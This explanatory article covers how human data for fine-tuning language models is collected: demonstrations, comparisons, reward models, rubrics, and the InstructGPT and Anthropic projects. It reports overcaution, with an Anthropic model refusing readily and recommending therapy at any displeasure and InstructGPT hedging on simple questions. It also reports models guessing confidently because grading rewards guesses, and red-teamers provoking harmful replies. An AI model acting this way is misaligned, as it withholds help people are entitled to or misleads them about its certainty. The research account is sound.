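# Human Data for Fine-Tuning Language Models: How It Is Collected and Why It Became a Bottleneck

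## What people produce for fine-tuning, and how training uses it

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting it one small piece at a time. In pre-training, the model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller, more selective set of material so that it answers questions and follows instructions. People write, rank, correct or grade some of this material specifically for fine-tuning, and what they produce is usually called "human data".

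A labeller is anyone, paid or volunteer, who does this work; companies also call them annotators, contractors, AI trainers or experts. Developers hire some labellers directly and reach many others through vendors, companies that recruit and manage labellers and sell the data they produce. For example, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 7,000 labellers in over 80 countries through two vendors for *HelpSteer3*, a public dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA.

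### What a base model does with a question

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and pre-training raises the probability of the one that came next in the training text. A model that has been pre-trained but not fine-tuned is called a base model. It continues the text it is given, even when that text is a question. The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with "What is the capital of Germany?"

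Another chapter of the RLHF Book compares how a base model and a fine-tuned model continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model, Llama 3.1 405B, gave the right name, then continued with unrelated calendar entries and scraps of web page. The fine-tuned model, Tülu 3 405B, gave the name and the dates of both terms in two sentences and stopped. The base model evidently had the fact too, so the models differed in how they used it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

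Suppose a person types, "I take lisinopril for high blood pressure. Can I take ibuprofen for a sore knee?" Health forums contain many questions like this, so a base model may continue with another patient's question, or with the kind of confident but wrong reply that strangers post. Labellers can do four things with this prompt.

### Demonstrations and supervised fine-tuning

The most direct kind of data is a demonstration, which is a prompt together with an answer that a person has written or corrected. If the prompt asks whether someone on lisinopril can take ibuprofen for a sore knee, the answer might be: "Check with your pharmacist or doctor first. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make lisinopril work less well, and together the two can harm the kidneys, especially if you are dehydrated or also take a diuretic. Paracetamol is usually a safer choice for a sore knee."

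Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model on many such pairs. The method is next-token prediction again, with one change: the loss, the number that training tries to make small, counts only the tokens of the answer. For one demonstration it is

loss = − Σ log p(answer token | prompt, earlier answer tokens)

where the sum runs over every token of the answer and p is the probability that the model gave to the token the labeller actually wrote. If an answer had three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss would be 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or about 1.02 (with natural logarithms). It would reach zero only if the model were certain of every token in advance. The prompt still shapes each prediction, but the model gets no credit for predicting the prompt itself, so it learns to answer questions and not to ask them.

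Every word of the labeller's text is therefore part of the target. If the demonstration leaves out the kidneys, training pushes the model towards leaving them out too.

To write a demonstration, a labeller therefore needs to know the subject or be able to look it up reliably, and to write clearly in the style the developer wants. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, most contractors had at least an undergraduate degree, and a demonstration took them about 15 minutes. A labeller who already knew the drugs could answer the ibuprofen question in perhaps five minutes. Baichuan, a Chinese developer, wrote in its *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024) that it was "unrealistic and uneconomical" to expect labellers always to produce high-quality answers on tasks that need expertise or creativity.

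### Comparisons, the reward model and reinforcement learning

Labellers can also judge answers that the model writes. In a comparison, a labeller decides which of two or more answers to the same prompt is better. Suppose one answer is a flat yes ("Ibuprofen is a common painkiller and is safe at the dose on the packet") and the other is a vague warning ("Ibuprofen can interact with blood pressure medicines. Please consult your doctor"). A competent labeller picks the warning, even though it explains nothing and offers no alternative, because the task is only to choose the better answer.

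Many projects also record how strong the preference is. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's labellers chose among four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", and Meta trained only on pairs rated at the top two levels.

A reward model turns these judgements into scores. It is usually a language model with an altered final layer, so that it takes in a prompt x and an answer y and gives out a single number, r(x, y). Its training rests on an assumption about how scores relate to choices, known as the Bradley–Terry model: the probability that a labeller prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. If y_w is the answer the labeller preferred and y_l the one that lost, then

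P(y_w preferred) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting the reward model means making the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising, over all the pairs,

loss = − log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Suppose the reward model currently gives the vague warning 1.5 and the flat yes 0.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller will prefer the warning. The labeller did prefer it, and the loss is 0.31. If the labeller had chosen the flat yes, the gap would have been −1, the predicted probability of that choice 27%, and the loss 1.31, which would have pushed the scores to change much more. Adding 10 to both scores would change neither the probabilities nor the loss, because both depend only on the gap. A high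 score therefore means only that an answer ranks above the alternatives, not that it is good in absolute terms.

To collect pairs faster, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of four contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

The language model then writes answers to further prompts, and the reward model scores each one. Reinforcement learning uses these scores to adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Training also penalizes the language model when its outputs differ too much from those of the supervised fine-tuned model, which limits how far it can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

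Training on human comparisons in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The sequence of demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning became the standard recipe with InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that Ouyang and colleagues trained. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Meta used for Llama 3, is a variant that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. The judgements can also come from a model, as comparisons or grades, and are then called AI feedback. Training examples that a model has written are called synthetic data. A verifiable reward is a signal from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

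Comparing answers takes judgement more than fluency. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that one of the core intuitions behind the method is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. Timings from three projects partly support this. Within each project, people were timed both comparing and writing on the same sort of material: *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), on summaries of Reddit posts; *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), on passages from books; and WebGPT.

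| Material | One comparison | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | about 1 minute | about 3¼ minutes |
| Summaries of book passages, including reading | about 4 minutes | about 6½ minutes |
| Researched answers to questions | about 10 minutes | about 15 minutes |

Comparing takes two-thirds less time than writing on Reddit posts, but only a third less on researched answers. This evidence comes from only three projects, and the Reddit figures exclude anything that took over seven minutes, which probably lowers the writing times more than the comparing times. The saving is probably smaller on hard questions because a labeller has to read and check the material for either task, and that takes up most of the time. Projects can spread the reading time over several comparisons. When labellers on the book project made three comparisons per passage, each took about 1.8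 minutes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), labellers took almost seven minutes to choose between two long answers based on a source document. Comparing the ibuprofen pair might take two or three minutes if the labeller knows the drugs.

Comparisons are faster to produce than demonstrations but provide less information. By the book project's estimate, a comparison yields less than one bit, the amount in a single yes or no, while a demonstration may yield thousands.

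### Edited answers

Labellers can also edit a model's answer, which combines judging and writing. The labeller takes the vague warning, keeps its advice to ask a doctor, adds what ibuprofen does to blood pressure and the kidneys, and suggests paracetamol. The edited answer can serve both as a demonstration and as the preferred answer in a new comparison. At Meta, labellers could improve the answer they had just chosen, so some prompts had three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Baichuan required an edit whenever the best available answer fell short of the company's standard.

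Editing a model's answer takes most of the skills needed to write a demonstration, plus the patience to find faults in text that reads smoothly. In *Beemo* (2024), a collection of machine-written text revised by experienced editors, each editor read the prompt and the answer, judged whether the answer was relevant, checked facts where necessary, corrected errors and style, and proofread the result. The guidelines recommended changing between 20% and 40% of the answer.

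Editing the ibuprofen answer would probably take five to ten minutes, which may not be much quicker than starting afresh. On the Reddit summaries, labellers took an average of 183 seconds just to write down what was wrong, against 196 to write an ideal summary. CH-Wang and colleagues regard direct editing as mentally demanding and hard to scale, so they had labellers mark the passages they liked or disliked and give reasons, and a model did the rewriting. Marking added only 9% to the time for a plain comparison.

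Editing also has an incentive problem, which Wang and colleagues encountered with HelpSteer3. Three to five people wrote feedback on each answer, which a separate pool of editors then received. Some editors ignored the feedback and changed what they thought needed changing. When the researchers inspected such disagreements, the feedback writers were right much more often than the editors. The researchers' explanation was that serious faults require long edits, so editors had a reason not to find them.

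### Rubrics

A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually with points attached, for grading answers to one task. One for the ibuprofen question might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure or weaken lisinopril | +8 |
| Mentions the risk to the kidneys | +8 |
| Suggests a suitable alternative, such as paracetamol | +5 |
| Advises checking with a pharmacist or doctor | +4 |
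| States without qualification that the combination is safe | −10 |

The flat yes scores −10, the vague warning 4, and the full demonstration 25. The rubric records how far the warning falls short and why, as well as that it beat the flat yes, which was all the comparison recorded. A person or a model can apply the rubric to any number of new answers, and the total can replace the reward model's score in reinforcement learning.

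Published rubrics vary widely in length. They average about four criteria in *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of AI systems on professional work such as law and investment banking, and have between 20 and 43 in *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which covers long research tasks. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for law and finance, set strict rules for drafting them. Experts gave each criterion a weight from −10 to +10. Each criterion had to test exactly one thing, and together the criteria had to cover every aspect of a perfect answer. An independent expert then reviewed the list.

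Writing a rubric is the most demanding of the four tasks, because the author has to foresee what good and bad answers will look like. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) reports the effort in unusual detail. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours producing 3,108 accepted rubrics, an average of 17.7 minutes each, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. Those rubrics were used to grade clinical notes, not to train a model, but writing a rubric for training takes the same kind of thought.

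### Four meanings of "bottleneck"

A bottleneck is the step that limits a whole process, so improving the other steps does little good. People in the industry often call human data a bottleneck without specifying what is scarce. It could be any of four things, and evidence that one is scarce doesn't show that the others are.

In the simplest sense, human data is a bottleneck if developers could use more of it but go without because of the price. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes the cost of having experts write them as prohibitive. One of its examples is HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. Lambert puts a smaller contract for comparisons at around $500,000. That could be too much for a university project but a minor expense for a company that spends billions on computing.

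A project can run short of time even when it has enough money. Lambert describes a typical contract for comparisons as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with the buyer hoping to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth. Buyers have to book work on mathematics or code weeks ahead. Stockpiling comparisons helps little, because they are most useful when the answers come from a recent version of the model being trained. Demonstrations do not have this restriction. The clinicians' 919 hours took five months to collect, or roughly two hours a week from each clinician.

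The supply of qualified people is a separate limit if higher pay doesn't attract enough of them soon enough. Almost any careful reader can compare two holiday itineraries, but *ProfBench* (2025) relied on people with doctorates or MBAs for its work in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting. The paper notes how hard it is to recruit, for instance, physics PhDs with industry experience. The meaning of "expert" varies, though, and in *ResearchRubrics* it meant someone with a strong technical background and skill in designing tasks, not a specialist in the subject of each prompt.

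The remaining candidate is the ability to tell good data from bad. Lambert expects buyers to throw out a larger share of the early batches for poor quality, which assumes they can recognise it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) mentions two possible checks: the agreement rate, which is how often two labellers give the same judgement on the same item, and gold items, which are tasks whose correct label the project already knows. On the Reddit summaries, 17 labellers judged ten gold items and matched the researchers' choices 81% of the time and one another's 70% of the time. Both checks can fail on harder material. Two labellers who have never heard of ibuprofen's effect on the kidneys may agree about the flat yes, and a gold item will reveal their mistake only if the person who set its label knew about the effect.

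## Comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning

Ouyang and colleagues argued that base models aren't good enough to use as they are, which is why a shortage of human data matters. At the time, OpenAI was selling access to one such model, GPT-3. Predicting web text and following instructions are different goals, they argued, so a base model serves a customer well only when the most likely continuation of an instruction happens to be a good response. Often it isn't, because an instruction on the web may be one item in a list of exercises, and the model may continue with another exercise. A larger model predicts such lists better, so size alone doesn't bring its output closer to what the customer wanted.

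Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reported an example from the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike. GPT-3 might respond to the prompt "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old" with similar requests, such as one to explain climate change to a six-year-old. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike said that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern, as if the prompt were "text on a random webpage". The fine-tuned model, InstructGPT, replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

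Ouyang and colleagues gave similar examples. Asked in French for a short story about a frog travelling to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story requests, also in French. Asked what a list was for in a piece of code, it wrote four multiple-choice options and no answer. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the problem, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time. It could do many tasks with the right wording, so a fair test has to give the base model a good prompt as well as a bare one.

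### The InstructGPT experiment

The judges were about 40 contractors, who had also produced the training data. They compared answers to prompts from OpenAI customers whose prompts had not been used in training. In the wider set of prompts that OpenAI collected, 46% were requests to generate text, 12% were open questions and 11% were requests for ideas.

The models had 1.3 billion, 6 billion or 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At each size, the researchers compared plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a prefix of examples to get it to follow instructions, a version with supervised fine-tuning only, and InstructGPT, which also had reinforcement learning. Two of the researchers each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 to find candidate prefixes, and the team used the prefix that scored highest with the reward model.

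Labellers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT's answers to those of the 175B GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger, even when GPT-3 had the prefix. Direct comparisons at the largest size gave these results, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Opponent of the 175B InstructGPT | How often labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 with the bare prompt | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with example prompts | 71 ± 4% |
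| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN, a public collection of academic tasks | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0, another such collection | 79 ± 4% |

A good prompt therefore recovered some of the difference, but well under half of it if 50% counts as a tie. Fine-tuning also took little computation. The 175B reinforcement learning run used less than 2% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3.

The FLAN and T0 models show that the gain depended on fine-tuning with examples of the work customers wanted done. Each had trained on about a million examples, while the supervised model had trained on labellers' demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Yet the FLAN model won only about 30% of its comparisons with the supervised model, and the T0 model about 27%. Ouyang and colleagues call this "slightly worse", which seems to understate the gap. They attribute it to academic datasets favouring tasks that a program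 can mark, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

Labellers also checked for invented facts on closed tasks, such as summarization, where the answer should use only information from the prompt. Averaged over the model sizes, 41% of GPT-3's answers contained invented facts, compared with 21% of InstructGPT's.

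The researchers tested whether InstructGPT was preferred only because it had been trained on its judges' preferences. They hired a separate group of labellers who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. They also trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the labellers and tested them on the rest. These models predicted the unseen labellers' choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labellers whose choices had been used in training. The prompts might also have favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for an earlier version of it, but the results barely changed on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

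These checks make it unlikely that InstructGPT had merely learned the quirks of 40 people. The original and new labellers could still have shared a bias, because they came from the same vendors. They also weren't the customers who had written the prompts, so they had to infer what those customers wanted.

Fine-tuning also introduced faults in InstructGPT. Reinforcement learning lowered its scores on several academic tests of reading comprehension and translation, though mixing pre-training text back in reversed most of the decline. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model cited theories from unnamed experts. It also hedged on simple questions, such as what a fast cannonball does to a pumpkin. The researchers suspected that it hedged partly because they had told labellers to reward humility.

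### False beliefs in the training text

An answer that labellers prefer can still be false. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested accuracy separately from preference, using 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. A model that predicts web text well should repeat falsehoods that are common on the web. *TruthfulQA* calls such answers imitative falsehoods.

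The largest models in each family were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied only "You smash a mirror", which is true but useless, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. The best result was 58% true answers, from the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged honesty. A person with internet access and about two minutes per question scored 94%.

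Two features of the test exaggerate the trend. "No comment" counts as true, which raises the scores of small models that give little information. For 437 of the questions, the researchers had discarded candidates that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which made the test harder for that model. But GPT-Neo/J wasn't used in this selection and showed the same decline. The researchers then changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and the larger models did better on these versions, which is good evidence that the models were repeating misconceptions and weren't simply confused by the phrasing. The models all date from 2021 or earlier, so their scores don't show how current models would perform, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the models' age.

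Lin, Hilton and Evans concluded that fine-tuning on a goal other than imitating the web was more promising for improving truthfulness than scaling up models. The InstructGPT results supported this only modestly. Ouyang and colleagues describe its gains on TruthfulQA as "small but significant", and the 1.3B version did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. In their preprint, they reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in the conference version they wrote only "more often".

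### Errors that clean text would not prevent

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved that a well-trained base model will produce plausible falsehoods, usually called hallucinations, even if its training text contains none.

The proof links writing to a simpler task, telling valid statements from errors. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the much larger set of plausible errors. Any model can be turned into a classifier with one rule: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Half the classifier's test items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. Then

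rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the share of text that the model places above the threshold and the share that really belongs there. The classifier can fail in two ways, and each adds to the errors the model produces. If it accepts an error, the model has given that error a probability above 1/|E| and so will sometimes produce it. If it rejects a valid statement, the model has given that statement too little probability, and when errors vastly outnumber valid statements, most of the missing probability has gone to errors.

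No pattern links a person's name to their birthday, so a model that has never seen the date can only guess among 365 options. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once so far.

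A model could avoid these errors by always writing "I don't know", but it would then predict text very poorly, and pre-training would correct this. Pre-training also keeps δ small, since a model can lower its loss by adjusting probabilities that are systematically too high or too low. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 are consistent with this. On multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. A model therefore has to learn to decline to answer mainly during fine-tuning.

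Fine-tuning reduces common misconceptions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that much of the models' guessing remains because of how developers grade them. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, even a wild guess has a better expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should decline. At 95%, it is 0.5, so the model should answer. The diagnosis is an argument from incentives, but it plausibly extends to human data. Labellers teach the model to guess when they prefer a confident guess to an honest "I don't know", or write a rubric that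 gives "I don't know" no points.

### Demonstrations of facts the model lacks

Demonstrations can cause a related problem when a labeller includes a fact that the base model never learned, because training then rewards the model for stating something it has no basis for. Researchers had long suspected that this teaches models to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024).

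The researchers used short factual questions, such as where a town is located or who founded an organisation. To find out which answers the model already had, they gave it each question with ten different sets of examples, and sampled further answers with some randomness. If the model never produced the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on new questions.

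The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on the test fell, and a simple formula described the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the dataset, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. If half the dataset is unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% once the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones. After it has learned the unknown examples too, the formula gives 36.4%.

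Long training on unknown facts alone did far more damage. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy was 25.8%, compared with 40.0% for a model trained only on facts it already knew well. Training on unknown facts had made the model worse at using what it had learned in pre-training, since it correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions that the base model had always answered correctly.

The harm could largely be avoided by stopping training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after five to ten passes. Unknown examples then made almost no difference because the model had learned few of them. Removing them before training also worked and did not reduce accuracy. The experiment covers one model and one-line answers, and every wrong answer counted as a sign of hallucination, so the size of the effect on longer demonstrations is uncertain. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced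 Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) notes that earlier studies concentrated on this kind of question. It also describes a possible mechanism from other work, in which learning a new fact makes a model more likely to produce the names in the answer, even in unrelated contexts.

This means that a correct demonstration can still be bad training data if the base model lacks the facts in it. A labeller who explains what ibuprofen does to the kidneys can't tell whether the base model already has that fact. Someone has to test the model to find out, and the result may be different for the next model.

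### Prompting a base model in place of tuning it

If the facts come from pre-training, fine-tuning may mostly change how a model presents them. OpenAI leaned towards this view in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which says fine-tuning "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach by prompting.

Earlier in 2023, the LIMA project had fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 examples. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues asked whether a base model needed any tuning at all. Their method, URIAL, puts about 1,000 tokens of general instructions and sample questions with answers before the user's question. The three sample answers are written in a chatbot's style, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a short summary.

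When OpenAI's models judged responses to 1,000 test prompts, two base models given the URIAL prompt scored higher than their fine-tuned versions. Mistral-7B scored 4.63 out of 5 against 4.44 for its tuned version, and Llama-2-70B scored 4.74 against 4.67. The weaker Llama-2-7B scored 4.33 with the prompt, below its tuned version's 4.47. In one case, the base Mistral model correctly said that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, and the tuned model denied it.

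Lin, Ravichander and colleagues also compared the models token by token. They had a tuned model write an answer, then checked which token the base model would have chosen at each position. The tuned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the larger differences were in words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", which set the style or introduce a warning.

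This is weaker evidence than it looks, because at every position the base model was continuing an answer that the tuned model had begun. If that answer opens with "Check with your pharmacist", almost any model can continue it sensibly. On its own, the base model might have opened with "Yes", and the rest of the answer would have been different. In the pairs of models they examined, 5% to 7% of the tuned model's tokens fell outside the base model's top three choices. That is about eight to ten tokens in a 150-token answer, and changing a few early ones can decide whether the advice is safe.

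URIAL did not require users to train a model, but it still relied on earlier human labelling. Its instructions came from the tuned version of Llama 2, and its samples copied the style of ChatGPT, which had been developed with human feedback. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues expected that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need tuning.

The main reply was *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024), which tested URIAL on more models, including base GPT-4. It used MT-Bench, a test in which each question has a follow-up and GPT-4 scores the answers out of 10.

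| Model | Base model with URIAL | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (v0.1) | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

The two models that nearly tied with their tuned versions were both in the original URIAL experiments. For the other models, much of the gap came from follow-up questions, on which base GPT-4 scored 5.04 and the tuned model 9.03. URIAL's examples were all single exchanges. Adding two-turn examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, still a point below the tuned version.

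Comparing only first answers is fairer. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the 70B base model's score with URIAL rose from 7.61 to 7.71, while the fine-tuned version's score rose from 7.37 to 8.96. Better pre-training evidently didn't make fine-tuning less useful, and if anything, developers got more out of fine-tuning.

Some of URIAL's success also came from the settings used to generate text. When Mistral-7B (v0.2) was set to always pick the most likely token, with a penalty for repetition, it scored 6.61 on first answers without examples in its prompt, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The fine-tuned model did well under almost any settings.

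Zhao and colleagues then gave prompting and tuning the same model-written examples. On first answers, the two methods did equally well for Mistral-7B with up to 50 examples, but only tuning kept improving with more. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was ahead at 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to catch up. Tuning was consistently better on follow-up questions for both models. A prompt is therefore a reasonable substitute for tuning when examples are very few and conversations are short, but most people want much more than that from an assistant.

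More recent tests have had mixed results. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and tuned versions of six models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, on their knowledge of real-world statistics. The tuned version did as well or better overall in every pair, though tuning lowered some DeepSeek and Gemma scores on individual tasks. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) found that every base model it tested except the smallest Qwen3 beat its tuned version on medical calculations when the prompt included one worked example. On school mathematics, the base version of Qwen3-14B reached 97.7% with no examples.

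A program can check the answers to problems like these, so they test what a model can work out but show very little about whether it would be pleasant or safe to consult. Recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may also have been trained on the output of other language models, a possibility that *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) says nobody can rule out. It treats davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as relatively free of this influence. A current base model may have learned to answer questions partly from text that fine-tuned models wrote, and so have benefited indirectly from labellers' work.

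## Developers' published accounts of their labelling

Few developers have described in any detail how they obtained their human data. The fullest accounts date from 2022 to 2024 and come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the volunteer project OpenAssistant. In 2022, OpenAI's labellers wrote many of the answers that its models learned from. By 2024, Meta's labellers mostly chose between answers that models had written, and sometimes edited them.

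### InstructGPT

OpenAI found its 40 or so contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a vendor. Some customers' prompts touched on sensitive subjects, so Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who would notice harmful text and who were alert to the preferences of different demographic groups. They screened candidates in four ways:

1. Candidates flagged sensitive text, such as toxic, sexual or political passages, in prompts and answers that the researchers had also marked.
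2. They ranked several model answers to the same customer prompt, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
3. They wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that called for tact, and the researchers graded each answer from 1 to 7.
4. They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

OpenAI used soft cutoffs of about 75% agreement on the flagging and ranking, and about 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The last question stood in for demographic criteria, which OpenAI could not legally use in hiring. It had no score, so the final selection was partly subjective. None of the four tests measured whether a candidate knew medicine, law or any other subject well.

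Screening probably doesn't explain the labellers' preference for InstructGPT, although choosing people who agree with the researchers could in principle produce a team that shares their tastes. The second group of labellers had not taken the screening test and preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

OpenAI needed prompts before the contractors could write demonstrations. GPT-3's customers seldom sent the model plain instructions, so the contractors wrote the first ones. Some were arbitrary tasks, and others were based on the uses that customers had described when applying for access. For a third kind, a contractor wrote one instruction with several worked examples, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" followed by tweets marked "Positive" or "Negative". The researchers turned each template into several demonstrations by asking for the answer to one example and putting others in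 the prompt, so a template with five tweets could yield five demonstrations.

| Training data | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Prompts with ranked answers | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |

The total of 12,725 therefore overstates how much people wrote. Half of the answers to labellers' own prompts were no longer than 18 tokens, or about a dozen words. Based on average lengths, all the answers, including those OpenAI kept back for validation, totalled about 620,000 tokens.

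The number of prompts is probably a better measure of the labellers' contribution than the number of pairs compared. Labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which produced somewhere between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs. But pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, since a labeller who dislikes an answer will place it below all the others. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together as if they were separate judgements, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning that it learned those particular pairs and did worse on new ones. Processing all the pairs from a ranking together solved this.

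The instructions changed during the project. Labellers put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but in the final evaluation they prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness, qualities that Ouyang and colleagues describe as "what we really care about". Prioritising them in training would have required deciding when the model should refuse a request, which the researchers left for later work.

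The two sets of instructions can lead to different choices on a question like the one about ibuprofen and lisinopril. A labeller following the training instructions could defend choosing the flat yes, because it answers the question and the vague warning hardly does. The evaluation instructions allowed a labeller to prefer a much more helpful answer that was slightly less truthful, but not on medical or legal advice, so an evaluator should prefer the vague warning. The reward model was therefore trained on labels made to a different standard from the one the evaluators applied. If anything, this should have counted against InstructGPT in its comparisons with GPT-3.

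### Anthropic's crowdworkers and OpenAssistant's volunteers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), published a month after OpenAI's paper, described a project at Anthropic that collected only comparisons. A worker typed a request into a chat window, read two answers, picked one and continued the conversation from it. In one version, workers asked for help with anything they liked and chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one.

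Most of the data came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where the researchers invited workers in the United States who had its "master" qualification. They hired others on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, which made it easier to reward careful work. The Mechanical Turk workers were much faster, however. The researchers also spot-checked the wider, international pool on Mechanical Turk and found considerably lower quality.

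The researchers read the conversations of the most prolific workers and kept those who wrote well and varied their subjects, guessing that they would also be better judges. They didn't select workers by how well their choices matched anyone else's. The guess looks doubtful in hindsight, as the workers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time. The researchers also largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one. Workers had instructions not to reward lying, yet they often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work.

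| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The first model, which behaved like a base model with sample conversations in its prompt | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several answers (usually 16), as scored by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with reinforcement learning and replaced about once a week | 22,000 | none |

Asking red-teamers to choose the worse answer was a mistake. Each choice steered the conversation towards more harmful replies, so the data contained plenty of bad behaviour and few examples of a thoughtful response to a harmful request. Refusing was the easiest way for the model to score well. Earlier versions recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly corrected this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, and advised others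 to have labellers choose the better answer throughout. Hiring better workers would not have solved the problem, because the workers had followed their instructions.

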